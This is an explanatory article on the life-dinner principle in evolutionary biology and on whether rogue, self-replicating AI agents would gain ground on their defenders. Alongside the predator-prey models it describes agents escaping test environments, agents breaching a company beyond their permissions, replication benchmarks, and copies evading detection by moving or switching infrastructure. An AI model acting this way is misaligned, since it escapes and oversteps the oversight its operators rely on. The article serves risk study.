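# The life-dinner principle and arms races between rogue AI agents and their defenders

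## Rogue AI agents, defenders and evolutionary arms races

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that keeps itself running outside the control of anyone entitled to run it. The agent consists of a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, sending messages or renting a server. Researchers discuss rogue agents mostly as a future danger, and they often borrow from biology because software that copies itself while people try to delete it resembles a hunted animal. In biology, the life-dinner principle holds that the side with more to lose in each encounter is under stronger selection and so gets ahead. A rogue agent that loses an encounter faces deletion, while the firm or agency hunting it may lose very little. Whether this difference gives the agent an advantage depends on what is evolving and how.

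The definition depends on control, not motive. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objected to calling the agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 "rogue", since in his view they did what their training had rewarded. That may well be right, but an agent can pursue a human's goal exactly and still be rogue if nobody entitled to stop it can do so. Conversely, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 went far beyond their permissions, but they were part of a test their developer was running. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described how an agent might become rogue. It would contact a cloud provider and get itself running on hardware its developer does not control, where it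 would either pay its own bills or go unnoticed by the people paying them. It would then hack more machines or find money to rent them.

A copy is one running instance of a rogue agent. The agent spreads from machine to machine as a bundle of files: the weights (numbers set in training that determine how the model responds), the prompt (the model's standing instructions, in plain text) and the tools (scripts and programs the model can call). A lineage is all the copies descended from one original, with whatever changes they have picked up, so it can continue after any one copy is deleted.

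A single copy can also be spread across several machines. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic spread one model of 26 billion parameters over fifteen Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, with two of the model's layers on each box. The fifteen boxes together hold one copy, which stops if any box drops out, unless another box holds the same layers. Michael Bailey, who studies computer worms at Georgia Tech, argued in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that this splitting makes "self-replicating" something of a misnomer. It at least makes the births and deaths of copies harder to count.

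### The defenders

A defender is any person, firm or agency that finds, blocks or deletes rogue agents, or protects the systems they target. AI laboratories can cut off an agent that still depends on their servers, and they guard the model weights because stealing them would free the agent from that dependence. Cloud hosts can close the account running a copy of the agent. Owners of targeted systems patch and wipe their machines. Police can seize servers and arrest people, which works better against a criminal running a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) than against an agent with no human operator.

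Internet providers also belong on the list. When providers quarantined customers whose devices the Mirai botnet had infected, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notification, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Most infections disappeared even without notification, but quarantine cut the share that remained from 26% to 8%. However, Mirai was an easier target than a rogue agent would be, because it needed human programmers to adapt it to each new type of chip.

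An encounter is one occasion when a defender's check or pursuit reaches a copy of a rogue agent, and a side's stake is what it loses if the other side wins.

### When copying becomes evolution

A population evolves by natural selection when its members differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants survive or multiply more than others because of their differences (unequal survival). The geneticist Richard Lewontin stated these three conditions in roughly this form in 1970. They apply to anything that copies itself, with or without DNA.

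Suppose a lineage has 100 copies, of which 60 fetch instructions from an internet address that defenders know about and 40 do not. Defenders delete half of the 60 and a tenth of the 40. That leaves 30 and 36, so the share using the known address has fallen from 60% to about 45% in one round. If the survivors' own copies keep the same habit, the change lasts. The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, expresses this in general form for traits that offspring inherit exactly:

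Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait (1 for a copy that uses the address, 0 for one that does not), w is a copy's chance of surviving, a bar marks an average, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average. In the example, the covariance between trait and survival is −0.096 and average survival is 0.66, so the share of copies that use the address falls by 0.145, from 60% to about 45%. If all the copies are alike, or if defenders delete copies without regard to the trait, the covariance is zero and selection on the trait stops.

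Variation is the hardest of the three conditions for an AI system to meet. Computers copy files exactly, and selection cannot act on identical copies. But a copy could retrain its weights or compress them to fit a smaller machine. More easily, it could edit its prompt, write a new script or keep notes on what worked. Most of the variation would probably be in prompts and tools, since text is easy to change and retraining needs hardware that a rogue agent running on TV boxes would not have.

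Rogue agents can easily inherit what earlier copies learned, which animals mostly cannot. An agent passes on everything it has learned when it gives a copy its whole folder of files. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, stressed this point in its account of recent work on AI evolution. Defenders would make survival unequal by deleting the copies they can find and missing the rest.

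Much simpler software has already met all three conditions. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* describes Avida, a research platform in which small self-replicating programs compete for memory and processor time. Copying errors supply the variation, and the faster replicators take over. An older system, Tierra, produced something closer to an arms race. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts how the ecologist Tom Ray released self-copying programs into a virtual computer, where shorter and faster ones soon evolved. Parasites that needed other programs to reproduce appeared next, followed by immunity to the parasites and parasites of the parasites. No program in Tierra could foresee anything, but Ray had built the mutations and the competition into the system, and nobody was trying to delete the programs.

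Researchers disagree about whether modern AI systems could evolve in the wild. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide what counts as fit and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment does the selecting. AI development today fits the breeder scenario, but a rogue lineage would fit the ecosystem scenario because humans would not control its selection or reproduction.

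The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but that the paper overstated how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defended their position, partly on the precautionary principle that regulators should not wait for certainty when the worst outcome is the collapse of society. They also argued, following Hendrycks, that even breeding can go wrong, since developers judge complex systems by their behaviour and may never see a rare catastrophic failure in testing. But they conceded that although AI systems have copied themselves in experiments, this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Precaution is a reason to regulate early, but it has no bearing on whether any lineage is evolving now. There is no agreed way to tell. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, pointed out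 that regulators lack a reproducible test for when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

### Selection and planning

A lineage could also change through planning, without selection. In the example above, selection shifted the lineage away from the known address because some copies were deleted and the survivors kept copying themselves, although no copy understood why. A capable agent might instead read a security firm's public report, see that defenders are watching the address, and switch to another one that afternoon. This requires foresight, but no copies have to be deleted and no generations have to pass.

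Bacteria do something halfway between planning and selection when they take up ready-made genes from other bacteria. An article in Stuff on the work of Müller and colleagues compares this to their argument that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive, then find and add the code. Planning and selection can also work together. One copy of an agent plans a change, its descendants inherit it, and defenders' deletions determine whether it spreads.

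The distinction matters because the life-dinner principle is a claim about selection pressure, meaning how much a small improvement in a trait raises an individual's expected survival and reproduction. Heavy losses make that pressure strong. A planner's rate of improvement depends more on what it knows and can do, so a copy of a rogue agent could improve quickly even if its lineage had never lost a member. Defenders improve almost entirely by planning. A cloud host tightens its checks because its managers decide to, and very few cloud hosts go out of business because of a rogue agent. Anyone applying the principle to rogue agents and defenders therefore has to specify whether each side is improving through selection or planning.

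### What it means to gain from an arms race

An arms race is a contest in which each side's improvement prompts the other to improve. Escalation is the resulting series of increases in effort or ability. A side can gain in three ways: by winning more encounters, surviving longer, or using fewer resources than its opponent. There is therefore no single scale for who is "ahead", although people often ask as if there were.

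Defenders can win a larger share of their encounters with a rogue copy without shortening the time it survives. Suppose a copy runs on a machine that defenders check once a week, with a capture probability (p), the chance that an encounter ends in deletion, of 0.1. On average the copy lasts ten checks, or ten weeks. Better scanners then double p to 0.2, and the copy responds by moving to machines that defenders check once a fortnight. It now lasts five checks on average, which is still ten weeks, although the defenders can truthfully report that their detection rate has doubled. If the scanners cost a million dollars and the move took a few hours of computing on a hijacked device, the defenders have also spent far more than the copy.

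### The evidence as of November 2026

By mid-November 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining population of rogue AI agents. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. After the outages, the US Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible.

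There are, however, tests of the skills that a rogue agent would need. The longest series comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government (2025) announced in December 2025, draws on a benchmark called RepliBench, whose tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and staying there. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

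The rise is steep, but the tasks are simplified, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests use simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible, and they examine skills one at a time. AISI therefore concludes that a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but that a model that passes them all still might not manage the whole sequence. The models did best at getting money and computing power and worst at copying themselves and keeping control of the machines afterwards. Difficulty keeping control is the important weakness in an arms race, because that is the stage at which defenders search for the agents.

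AISI also found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. However, Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint as showing self-replication without explicit prompting, so the question is unsettled.

Later tests have come closer to completing the full sequence. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who said that end-to-end success for Anthropic's models in one laboratory set-up rose from 6% to 81% within a year. In October 2026, the Anthropic study with the TV boxes, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), estimated that small models might be months away from replicating across cheap household devices, with the number of copies doubling over days. In the study's main test, GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, spread to all eight machines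 of an emulated Android network in four runs out of five.

The model entered the network through a port that had no password, and the researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success. Models small enough for cheap hardware could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. The hardware is also very slow. The fifteen boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 43 minutes for a page of a thousand tokens.

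Outside experts disagreed about this, mostly over timing and severity. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Geo News (*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026) that the paper was interesting but carried "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Engadget he would have guessed that the time to be really worried was the summer of 2027. Bailey expects self-replicating models to arrive in some form but considers their consequences an open question. None of the three describes a rogue population that already exists.

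Biologists framed the life-dinner principle for animals that breed and die, so applying it to rogue AI agents is an inference. The principle applies to software only if some lineage of agents eventually sustains itself against defenders, and if deletions shape that lineage more than planning does.

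## The life-dinner principle, its rival and the animal evidence

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs suggested unequal selection pressure as one possible reason why one side might have an advantage in an evolutionary arms race. They used an example from Aesop, in which the rabbit outruns the fox because a rabbit that loses the race dies, while a fox that loses only misses its dinner. They called this the life-dinner principle and argued for it without equations.

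### The argument from unequal stakes

Dawkins and Krebs argue that because losing a chase harms a rabbit more than a fox, a mutation that makes rabbits lose races will disappear from the rabbit population sooner than one that makes foxes lose races will disappear from the fox population. Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle* reproduces the passage. Rabbits therefore improve faster and end up ahead.

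Suppose foxes catch rabbits in 20% of chases, and each rabbit faces five chases during its breeding life. About 33% of ordinary rabbits survive all five. If a mutation raises a rabbit's chance of capture to 25%, only 24% of the rabbits that carry it survive, a loss of more than a quarter. If a mutation lowers a fox's success rate by the same five percentage points, to 15%, the fox eats a quarter fewer rabbits. The life-dinner principle depends on these similar losses having different effects on reproduction. A quarter fewer surviving rabbits means a quarter fewer parents, whereas a fox that eats a quarter less may still raise most of its cubs.

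Dawkins and Krebs recognised that foxes that fail often enough starve, but replied that such foxes "may get some reproduction in first" (quoted in McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024, *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*). A rabbit may also reproduce before a fox catches it, so the comparison depends on how many young each animal loses over its whole life. If foxes already live close to starvation, eating a quarter less could kill most slow foxes in their first winter, and slowness would disappear from foxes about as fast as from rabbits.

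McLean and colleagues, who tested the principle with equations, noticed that Dawkins and Krebs did not always separate the claim that the prey has more at stake in a single encounter from the claim that selection on the prey is stronger over many generations. The first claim is nearly always true, but the second needs assumptions about how often each animal has such encounters and what else kills it.

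*Evolutionary Arms Races and the Life-Dinner Principle* (Wadhawan, 2013) summarises the factors besides stakes that Dawkins and Krebs thought mattered. A predator that hunts many species is unlikely to become very good at catching any one of them, so each species has a better chance of getting ahead of it than of getting ahead of a specialist. Some groups of animals generally evolve faster than others, as mammals do compared with bivalve molluscs such as clams. A predator that learns a new hunting method can also wipe out in one lifetime an advantage that its prey took many generations to evolve.

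### Parasites have their lives at stake

The attacker can also be the side with its life at stake. The evolutionary biologist Flegr applies the principle to parasites in *Application of the “life-dinner” principle largely predetermines the outcome*. A parasite that loses to its host's defences generally dies, while a host that loses to a parasite generally only loses some fitness (its expected number of surviving offspring). The parasite is therefore in the rabbit's position, and the principle predicts that parasites will tend to get ahead of their hosts.

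Some parasites kill their hosts, but Flegr regards this as atypical, because a parasite usually does better if its host stays alive. One clear exception is the wasp *Aphidius ervi*, which lays its eggs inside pea aphids. The larvae kill the aphids as they grow, so both animals have their lives at stake and the principle predicts no advantage for either. Hosts also differ from prey in that many never pick up the parasite. In *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma*, Humphreys and Ruxton (2020) cite Wilfert and Jiggins, who give this as a second reason to expect weaker selection on hosts.

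A rogue agent running on someone else's computer resembles a parasite in this respect, because the owner may lose only some processing power. The comparison fails if the agent does serious damage, just as the parasite argument fails for the aphids.

### The rare-enemy principle

Dawkins himself soon proposed a principle that often predicts the opposite outcome. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), he argued that a species adapts little to an enemy that its members seldom meet. The usual example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the hosts to raise its chick. Every living cuckoo descends from an unbroken line of cuckoos that fooled their hosts, but many of the hosts' ancestors never met a cuckoo.

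Suppose cuckoos lay in 5% of nests and, for simplicity, that each host builds one nest in its life. There is then a 60% chance that a host's ancestors went ten generations without meeting a cuckoo, whereas a cuckoo's ancestors had to deceive a host in every generation.

When an enemy is rare, defending against it can do more harm than good. A host bird that throws out odd-looking eggs will sometimes throw out its own. Suppose it loses 2% of its young to these mistakes, while a host that accepts a cuckoo's egg loses its whole brood. The careful host then leaves fewer offspring than the careless one if cuckoos lay in 1% of nests, but more if they lay in 5%.

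The same reasoning applies to the rabbits, which each faced five chases in the earlier example. If foxes are so scarce that each rabbit faces only one chase, the slow mutation cuts a rabbit's survival from 80% to 75%, a loss of about 6% instead of more than a quarter. Slow foxes still eat a quarter fewer rabbits than other foxes. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so each predator has many more encounters than each prey animal does. The two principles therefore normally conflict, since the prey has more to lose in each encounter. The biologist Heather Henter combined the two principles in her 1992 dissertation on aphids and their wasps. She took Dawkins and Krebs to mean that prey should evolve faster unless predators are rare. Since predators usually are rarer than their prey, that exception could cover a large share of cases.

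In the cuckoo's case, however, both principles favor the cuckoo. A cuckoo chick dies if its host rejects it, while a deceived host loses a brood and can often breed again. The cuckoo is also rarer than its host. Its success is good evidence that one side can stay ahead for a long time, but does not show whether the stakes or the rarity is responsible. Rogue agents would be in the cuckoo's position if every copy had to get past defenders repeatedly while most defenders never met a copy.

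Dawkins and Krebs were particularly interested in why hosts detect cuckoo eggs so well and cuckoo chicks so badly. The common cuckoo's chick has a much brighter and redder mouth than the host's own young, yet even hosts that throw out badly matched eggs never reject it, according to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*. Dawkins and Krebs compared the host to a heroin addict who knows that the drug is killing him but cannot stop. On this view, the host's nervous system cannot resist the chick's bright mouth and loud begging. A simpler explanation is that a host that rejects most cuckoo eggs will seldom see a cuckoo chick, so it gains little from being able to recognise one.

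Rarity cannot explain every case, though. National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes “meh”* describes the Jacobin cuckoo, which lays in about one in five of the nests of its bulbul hosts. Its egg is white and twice the size of the bulbul's speckled brown ones, but the bulbuls leave it alone and feed the chick. On the same one-nest assumption as before, only 11% of bulbuls would have ancestors that went ten generations without a Jacobin cuckoo. Something else must be preventing the defence from evolving. Getting rid of such a large egg may do a bulbul more harm than good.

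### Starvation, diet and dangerous prey

Humphreys and Ruxton review several objections to the life-dinner principle that do not depend on rarity. The ecologist Peter Abrams argued in 1986 that a predator that catches too little prey dies just as caught prey does. The predator dies later, but selection still favors good hunters over bad ones. This seems right to me as a point about selection in general, and it means that Dawkins and Krebs's reply that a predator can breed first applies only to predators with food to spare.

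Andrew Sih (2005) added the reverse case, in which the prey is starving. A rabbit about to die of hunger gains little by escaping a fox. Sih also pointed out that a predator can survive missing a few meals but cannot stay for long in a large area without prey. Predators may therefore be under strong selection to find prey even where selection to win each chase is weak.

Abrams's other objection is that prey that are harder to catch can also become more common, which makes up for the predator's lower success rate. Suppose rabbits become twice as hard to catch and, because fewer of them die, twice as common. A fox that now chases twice as many rabbits eats as well as before, so it is under no new pressure to improve. Rabbits would then stay hard to catch, as the life-dinner principle predicts, but for a different reason. The objection works only where predators limit prey numbers. If the supply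 of grass limits the rabbits, escaping more often will not make them much more common, and the foxes will have less to eat.

Carlsson, Sarnelle and Strayer (2009) proposed comparing how much each species matters to the other. If foxes cause most rabbit deaths but live mainly on voles, selection on the rabbits to escape will be much stronger than selection on the foxes to catch them. If foxes eat almost only rabbits but disease kills most of the rabbits, selection will be stronger on the foxes. This amends the life-dinner principle more than it refutes it, because Dawkins and Krebs's argument works in the first case but not the second. But it means nobody can predict the outcome from the stakes of one encounter alone. Most prey also have several predators, which makes them less likely to evolve a defence against any particular one.

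Edmund Brodie III and Edmund Brodie Jr. (1999) raised two further problems. First, strong selection does not guarantee fast evolution, because it uses up the inherited differences it works on. Once nearly all rabbits are fast, few slow ones remain for foxes to remove, and further improvement has to wait for new mutations. Second, they doubted that predators would evolve much in response to their prey unless the prey were dangerous. A predator that attacks poisonous prey may lose its life as well as its dinner, which reduces or removes the imbalance. This point limits the scope of the life-dinner principle but supports the reasoning behind it, because it relies on predators adapting more when they have more at stake.

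Evidence from food webs (maps of which species eat which) fits the principle less well. McLean and colleagues cite three studies of food-web structure which found that traits for finding and eating prey typically evolve much faster than traits for avoiding being eaten. If prey were generally under stronger selection and evolved faster as a result, we would expect the opposite. But the studies infer these rates from patterns across whole communities and do not measure selection in any particular chase.

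### Why low hunting success proves little

Biologists have often used the life-dinner principle to explain why so many attacks fail. Humphreys and Ruxton collected examples of low success rates. The sea star *Meyenaster gelatinosus* catches and eats less than 2% of the moving chitons and snails it targets. A crab spider catches 1.6% of its preferred bumblebees, and two species of pitcher plant trap only 1–2% of the insects that visit them. Green tree frogs catch less than 22% of mosquitoes, and Forster's terns catch a fish on 24% of dives. Even lions usually succeed less than half the time after detecting prey.

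These figures show how encounters end, but not how strong selection is on either side. A pitcher plant uses almost no energy on each insect that gets away, so it may feed well enough at a 1% success rate. A lion uses a lot of energy and risks injury when it chases a zebra, so the same rate would probably starve it. The pitcher plant's low success rate is therefore weak evidence that insects are further ahead of pitcher plants than zebras are of lions. Low success could also result from abundant prey, as in Abrams's argument, or from predators giving up when the prey takes a risk, as in Humphreys and Ruxton's model.

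The ecologist Jeremy Greenwood observed in 1984 that some defences, such as gathering in groups, can even raise a predator's success rate. An animal in a large herd may still be safer than one on its own if the predator takes only one member of the herd at a time.

Scars are even weaker evidence. Almost 75% of the bottlenose dolphins in a 2001 study at Shark Bay, Western Australia, had scars from sharks. The scars show that many dolphins survive attacks, but not what share of attacks fail, because the study could not count the dolphins that sharks had killed.

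### Faster predators on the savannah

If life-and-death stakes made prey better runners than their predators, the difference should be visible in animals that chase and flee in the open. Wilson, Hubel and colleagues (2018) looked for this difference in northern Botswana in *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala*. They fitted five cheetahs, seven impalas, nine lions and seven zebras with collars that recorded position and acceleration during more than 5,500 runs. They also took small samples of hind-leg muscle and measured the power of single fibres in the laboratory.

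The predators were the better athletes in both pairs:

| Measure | Cheetah and impala | Lion and zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Highest recorded speed | 86 and 64 km/h | 74 and 50 km/h |
| Predator's advantage in acceleration | 50% | 24% |
| Predator's advantage in deceleration | 73% | 70% |
| Predator's advantage in turning | 15% | 10% |

Predators' muscle fibres were also about 20% more powerful, although the difference was statistically significant only between lions and zebras. Part of the gap in whole-body performance may come from weight, since carnivores hunt on an empty stomach and their prey carry a gut full of plants. The collars may also have missed the prey's best performance, because predators hunt often but any one impala or zebra seldom has to run for its life. Wilson and colleagues adjusted for this and thought they had captured the animals' highest performance, but they did not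 rule out that behaviour contributed to the gap.

These results contradict the literal idea that a rabbit outruns a fox. But a pursuer needs to be the better athlete just to have a reasonable chance, because the prey chooses when to turn and the predator can only react, so the results do not show that predators are winning. Wilson and colleagues simulated the last two strides of a hunt and found that prey do best by running at moderate speed and turning, since an animal running flat out has few options and is easy to predict. Slower animals can also turn more tightly. The radius of a turn is the square of the speed divided by the sideways acceleration. If both animals accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, an impala running at 10 metres per second turns in a radius of 10 metres, while a cheetah closing in at 13 metres per second needs about 17.

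In the simulation, a predator whose acceleration fell below about 80% of its real value soon caught too little to live on. The model predicted that a lone African wild dog would catch impala in 8.2% of hunts, but the observed rate was 15.5%. Wilson and colleagues attributed the gap to wild dogs catching impala opportunistically. Despite this mismatch, the model gives a good reason not to judge an arms race by comparing the two sides' abilities. Defenders could likewise have much better tools than a rogue agent and still catch few of its copies, if the agent chooses when and where to move.

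### Toxic newts and resistant snakes

The strongest field evidence of predators getting ahead comes from a case where the prey can kill the predator. Newts of the genus *Taricha*, in western North America, carry the nerve poison tetrodotoxin in their skin. Some carry up to 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people. The common garter snake still eats them in many places because it has evolved resistance to the poison.

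Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the two species at 28 sites from British Columbia to southern California. They measured the toxin in 383 newts and used earlier tests of 2,449 snakes, in which researchers injected the toxin and recorded how much it slowed the snakes' crawling. From these data they calculated how much eating a local newt would slow an average local snake. They called a site matched if the meal could leave the snake crawling at 15% to 85% of its normal speed. Below that range the snake is helpless or dead and the newt escapes, while above it the snake is unharmed and the newt always dies.

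Ten of the 28 sites were mismatched, all in the snakes' favor, and Hanifin and colleagues found no site where the newts were too toxic for the local snakes. They noted that this appears to contradict the life-dinner principle, which predicts that prey should get ahead.

The ten-to-nil count overstates how one-sided the result is. At six of the ten sites, the newts had little or no toxin, and the snakes had only about as much resistance as their ancestors. Those populations seem never to have entered an arms race, although they may have been in one long ago and since lost their burdensome defences. At the other four sites, the newts were fairly or highly toxic and the snakes were more resistant still. These sites are in two regions of California, and the snakes there belong to two related groups, so Hanifin and colleagues concluded that snakes had escaped the race in this way once or perhaps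 twice. One or two escapes are too few to establish a general advantage for predators.

The newts are also a poor test of the life-dinner principle in its ordinary form, since a snake that eats a newt too toxic for it can die. If the Brodies' earlier argument is right, such snakes should be under much stronger selection than a fox chasing a rabbit. Hanifin and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the pattern. Another explanation is genetic. At Willow Creek in California, the snakes' extreme resistance comes from a change to a single amino acid in a protein that the toxin attacks. One mutation with such a large effect can make a population resistant to far more toxin than the local newts can produce.

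Newt toxin and snake resistance were matched at most sites, and they generally rose and fell together across the whole range. Hague, Stokes, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, later found that the snakes' resistance also predicted how toxic the newts were along a north–south line of sites.

Once the snakes have escaped the arms race, the newts cannot catch up gradually. A newt slightly more toxic than its neighbours dies just as they do, so selection does not favour it. Only a newt toxic enough to harm the local snakes would have an advantage, and one may not appear for a long time.

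## A mathematical test of the principle

Forty-five years after Dawkins and Krebs proposed the life-dinner principle, McLean and colleagues tested it against the rare-enemy principle in two mathematical models. One model calculates how much longer prey and predators live after a small change in the capture probability. The other gives both animals a running speed and follows the race between them. Both models keep Dawkins and Krebs's assumption that the stakes are unequal.

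### The lifespan model

The lifespan model measures an animal's evolutionary success by how long it lives. McLean and colleagues hold both populations at a constant size, so whenever an animal dies, the offspring of a living animal takes its place. An animal that lives twice as long therefore has twice as many chances to leave a successor. The model needs these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
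| Nx, Ny | Number of prey and number of predators |
| a | Attacks each predator makes per unit of time |
| p | Capture probability, the share of attacks that kill the prey |
| μx | Rate at which prey die of anything except this predator |
| μy | Rate at which predators die of anything except starvation |
| b | How sensitive predators are to failed hunts |
| Wx, Wy | Expected lifespan of prey and of predators |

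The predators together make aNy attacks per unit of time and choose their targets at random, so each prey animal faces aNy/Nx attacks. A share p of these attacks kill. Adding the background deaths gives prey a total death rate of μx + apNy/Nx. If an animal's risk of dying stays constant through life, its expected lifespan is one divided by its death rate:

Wx = 1 / (μx + apNy/Nx)

A predator catches ap prey per unit of time. McLean and colleagues assume that it starves at a rate of b/(ap), so a predator that catches half as much starves twice as fast. An extra meal then matters little to a successful hunter and a great deal to a failing one. The predator's expected lifespan is

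Wy = 1 / (μy + b/(ap))

The "dinner" half of the life-dinner principle is in b. If b is small, predators can miss many meals before they starve.

Selection pressure in this model is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in p. Prey gain when p falls, and predators gain when it rises. Differentiating the two lifespans gives the pressure on prey (Sx) and on predators (Sy):

Sx = aNy / (μxNx + apNy)

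Sy = b / (bp + μy·a·p²)

Selection is stronger on prey when Sx is greater than Sy. If we multiply out that inequality, the term abpNy appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

b < (ap)² × (Ny/Nx) × (μy/μx)

Prey are therefore under stronger selection only if b is below a threshold that depends on six other quantities, and real animals may not meet this condition.

After rearranging, Sx is the share of prey deaths caused by the predator and Sy is the share of predator deaths caused by starvation, each divided by p. Selection is therefore stronger on whichever side has a larger share of its deaths caused by lost encounters. Suppose foxes cause 5% of rabbit deaths and starvation causes 20% of fox deaths. Selection to win chases is then four times as strong on the foxes, even though every rabbit that loses a chase dies. For rogue AI agents, the same comparison would be between the share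 of lost copies that defenders deleted and the share of failed defenders that failed because of rogue agents.

### A worked example

If each predator attacks once per unit of time (a = 1) and succeeds half the time (p = 0.5), and both background death rates equal 1, the threshold for b is 0.25 × Ny/Nx. This is 0.25 when there is one prey animal per predator and 0.025 when there are ten.

Now suppose b is 0.1. Starvation adds 0.2 to the predators' background death rate of 1, so about one predator in six starves. The pressures are as follows:

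| Prey per predator | Threshold for b | Pressure on prey | Pressure on predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.095 | 0.33 |

When predators and prey are equal in number, selection is twice as strong on the prey, as the life-dinner principle predicts. With ten prey per predator, it is three and a half times as strong on the predators. In every row, the prey have the same amount at stake in each encounter, but the share of them that die in encounters falls from a third to under 5%. Since prey usually outnumber their predators, the bottom row is probably closer to what is typical in nature, although that also depends on how easily the predators starve.

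Background death rates affect the threshold as much as population sizes do. If prey die of other causes five times as fast as predators do, the threshold at equal numbers drops from 0.25 to 0.05. A predator with a b of 0.1 would then be under stronger selection than its prey, even though the two are equally common.

The capture probability has a larger effect because the threshold depends on its square. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to a twenty-fifth of its former value. This also weakens the common argument that low hunting success means stronger selection on prey. *Predation Under Heat Stress*, for example, cites success rates such as 5% for grey reef sharks and 28% for leopards as confirmation. In the lifespan model, low success makes starvation more common and death by predation rarer, and both changes shift the pressure towards the predator.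 Low success may still be a sign that prey evolved good defences in the past, but it is poor evidence that they are under more pressure now. A predator can make up for a low p by attacking more often, since the threshold depends on the product ap.

### When nothing else kills

If prey die only from predation and predators die only from starvation, the threshold formula divides by zero, but the pressure on each side can be calculated directly. It equals 1/p for both, where p is the capture probability, so each side is under a pressure of 2 when p is 0.5 and 10 when p is 0.1. The pressures don't depend on b or the number of prey per predator.

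McLean and colleagues explain why, surprisingly, a predator that can miss a hundred meals should be under as much pressure as one that can miss three. The hardy predator already lives a long time, so it needs a large increase in lifespan to gain much on its rivals. The fragile predator lives a short time and needs only a small increase. The same improvement in hunting gives each predator the increase it needs. Lost encounters cause the same share of deaths on both sides, namely all of them, so the pressures have to match.

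The exact match depends on the formula for starvation, and McLean and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas are possible. If starvation rose with the inverse square of the catch instead, predators in this special case would be under twice the pressure of their prey, and if it rose with the inverse square root, they would be under half. I therefore treat the equality more as a useful correction to intuition than as a law. The model also counts only lifespan, but a fox that eats well may raise more cubs too, which would put further pressure on foxes.

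### The speed model

The lifespan model gives the pressure at one moment, but p changes as the two sides evolve. In the speed model, running speeds within each species follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean speed is x̄ for prey and ȳ for predators. When a predator meets a prey animal, the faster one wins.

McLean and colleagues use speed as a stand-in for any ability that decides encounters, so the model ignores the turning that lets slower impala escape cheetahs. The capture probability is the chance that a randomly chosen predator is faster than a randomly chosen prey animal. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, with a variance of 2 here, so

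p = Φ((ȳ − x̄) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean speeds are equal, p is 0.5. The model therefore gives "ahead" a definite meaning: predators are ahead when p is above 0.5, and prey are ahead when it is below.

The gradient of p, meaning how much p changes for each unit of extra mean speed, is

(1 / (2√π)) × exp(−gap² / 4)

where the gap is the difference between the two means. The gradient has the same size for both species, but extra prey speed lowers p and extra predator speed raises it.

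| Gap in mean speed | p if predators are faster | p if prey are faster | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.282 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

When the species are equally fast, a tenth of a unit of extra speed changes p by almost three percentage points. At a gap of 4, it changes p by about a twentieth of a point. Other things being equal, selection for speed therefore weakens on both sides as the gap grows. The leader gains little from extra speed because it already wins nearly every encounter. The trailing side gains little because a rabbit slightly faster than other rabbits is still slower than almost every fox, so how long it lives depends mostly on how long it takes a fox to find it. The newts that cannot catch up with highly resistant snakes are in much the same position.

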